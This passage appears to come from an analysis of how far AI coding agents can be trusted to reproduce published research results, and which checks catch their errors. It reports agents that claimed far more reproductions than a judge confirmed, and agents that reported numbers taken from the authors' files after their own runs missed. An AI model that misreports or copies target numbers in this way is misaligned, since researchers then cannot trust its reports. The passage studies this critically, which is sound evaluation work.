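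Another check is to use the same pipeline to recover an effect known to be real. If the pipeline can't find the known effect, its failure to find the disputed one is very weak evidence against that effect. In the cancer study, the agents reran the original analysis before each alternative, so the reviewers knew that the change in the bone-cancer result came from the new selection of patients rather than a broken program.

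Recovering a known effect can reveal faulty scoring, misread data or an experiment that is far too small. But the known effect needs to be about as large as the disputed one. With 30 questions per prompt, an agent would detect a rise in accuracy from 50% to 80% about 70% of the time, but would usually miss the ten-point effect in the earlier example. The check also won't reveal a mistake in a step that only the disputed experiment uses.

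Comparing configurations helps when the paper claims that one version works better than another. Faults that affect both versions equally may cancel out, and identical results suggest that the program ignored the difference or that someone invented the numbers. For instance, one RECLAIM paper proposes changing how language models scale their internal signals. In the released code, the setting for this change was in capital letters, but the program converted it to lower case before comparing, so the new method never switched on. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the fault by comparing the release with an earlier copy, then confirmed that the two versions gave different outputs before it started training.

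The comparison with the baseline in that run also raised doubt about whether the new method helps, even though the target number matched. The agent got a perplexity, a measure of prediction error, of 24.93 for the new method. This was within the 5% tolerance of the paper's 25.76, so the judge accepted it as a reproduction. But the agent's baseline scored 25.07, compared with 26.73 in the paper, so the new method's advantage shrank from 0.97 to 0.14. With only one seed, that could be chance, but a reader who wants to know whether the method helps would learn more from these two gaps than from the matching perplexity.

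A comparison can still fail to show whether the paper is wrong or the agent's attempt was flawed. If the new method's advantage appears only after long training, two runs cut equally short will show no difference. If the agent has misread the new method, the comparison will test the agent's version of it instead of the paper's.

Running the experiment at full scale with several seeds guards against truncated runs and unlucky seeds, but not against a substitution or a misread method, because every run repeats the same mistake. In the study of changing networks, the five results with the correct γ all fell between 98.88 and 98.92. Five runs with the wrong γ might have agreed just as closely, and an observer could have taken this as evidence that the published number was wrong. Full-scale runs also take a lot of compute, so it makes sense to match a baseline first.

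Independent attempts are better at catching one agent's slips, such as opening the wrong file or forgetting a correction. Different agents often fail on different tasks. In *FIRE-Bench*, Claude Code scored 82.6 on a task about getting models to reason step by step without asking them to, while OpenHands with GPT-5 scored 26.4. Someone who saw only the OpenHands attempt would have a much worse impression of the finding. On every task, at least one of the four agents averaged 20 or more.

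But agents can share a misreading, as they did in the task on race and medical predictions, and agreement may partly depend on who judges it. In the cancer study, two agents wrote their own analyses of each paper's research question. GPT-5.6 Sol found no contradiction with the paper's central conclusion in any of the 39 comparable reports, but it had written 19 of them. Still, the two agents were free to choose their own methods and almost never contradicted a paper's conclusion, which is some reason to take a contradiction seriously on papers of that kind.

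Asking the authors is the most direct way to fill a gap in the text. They could confirm that γ should be 0.9, explain which patients they excluded or supply a missing file. They are less likely to find the agent's mistakes unless they read its code, and they may not know about bugs in their own. They also have a stake in the answer, and Raff found that many do not reply. An author's explanation is more convincing if it predicts something the agent can test, for example that changing one setting will reproduce a whole table.

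A specialist who did not write the paper can help when its authors are silent or have too much at stake. In the cancer study, the medical co-author examined ten of the cases that models had flagged as serious challenges to a paper's conclusions. Nine did not hold up, because the alternative analysis was weaker than the original or only slightly qualified the conclusion. The tenth needs statistical advice. This was a small sample reviewed by one member of the team, but it suggests that most such flags would be wrong if sent to an editor without a specialist's review.

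Each of these checks misses some failures, so it helps to combine checks that miss different ones. Matching the baseline and then running at full scale would not reveal a misreading of the new method. A second agent that writes new code might catch the misreading, unless the paper's text misled both agents, in which case it makes sense to ask the authors.

### Matches that hide a genuine non-replication

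An agent can also make the opposite error and report a match for a result that does not hold. The nine RECLAIM runs that reported a number from the authors' files are especially troubling because the agent had already run the right experiment and missed the target. If any of those papers were wrong, the agent discarded evidence of that.

Agents' self-reports also tend to overstate success. RECLAIM's agents claimed 128 reproductions, but the judge confirmed only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43, and the judge confirmed ten of its runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, claimed only 19 when the judge confirmed 27, so at least eight of its successes went unclaimed.

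If the agent that misses 59% of true results and matches 5% of false ones by luck never cheats, one match raises the probability that the result holds from 0.80 to 0.97. If it instead replaces 30% of its misses with the published number, it "reproduces" about a third of false results, and a match raises the probability only to 0.88. A reported miss still lowers the probability by as much as before, because the copying removes the same share of misses from true and false results.

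Hiding the target number from the agent prevents most copying, but a match can be meaningless even when the agent computed the number itself. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) describes a run that recovered a published score almost exactly, but on a different subset of the data, so the run did not test the conclusion that the score was supposed to support. Someone reading the log could notice the different subset, but people have less reason to search a log when the numbers agree.

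A real discrepancy can also look like an ordinary agent failure. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026) examines ten tables from software-engineering papers that none of the tested systems could reproduce. For five of them, the authors had stored the results used in the paper alongside their code, but rerunning the code gave different results. The agents kept trying to reach the stored values, failed the grading each time, and ran out of steps. Listing the cause as "step limit reached" would blame the agent for a mismatch between the authors' code and their stored results.

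A different result on rerunning does not prove that the papers' conclusions are wrong, because the code may have random steps or a library may have changed. Still, an observer who dismissed all five as agent failures would never investigate the discrepancy. Rerunning the authors' code without telling the agent which numbers to reach would have exposed it, and several reruns would show whether randomness could explain it.
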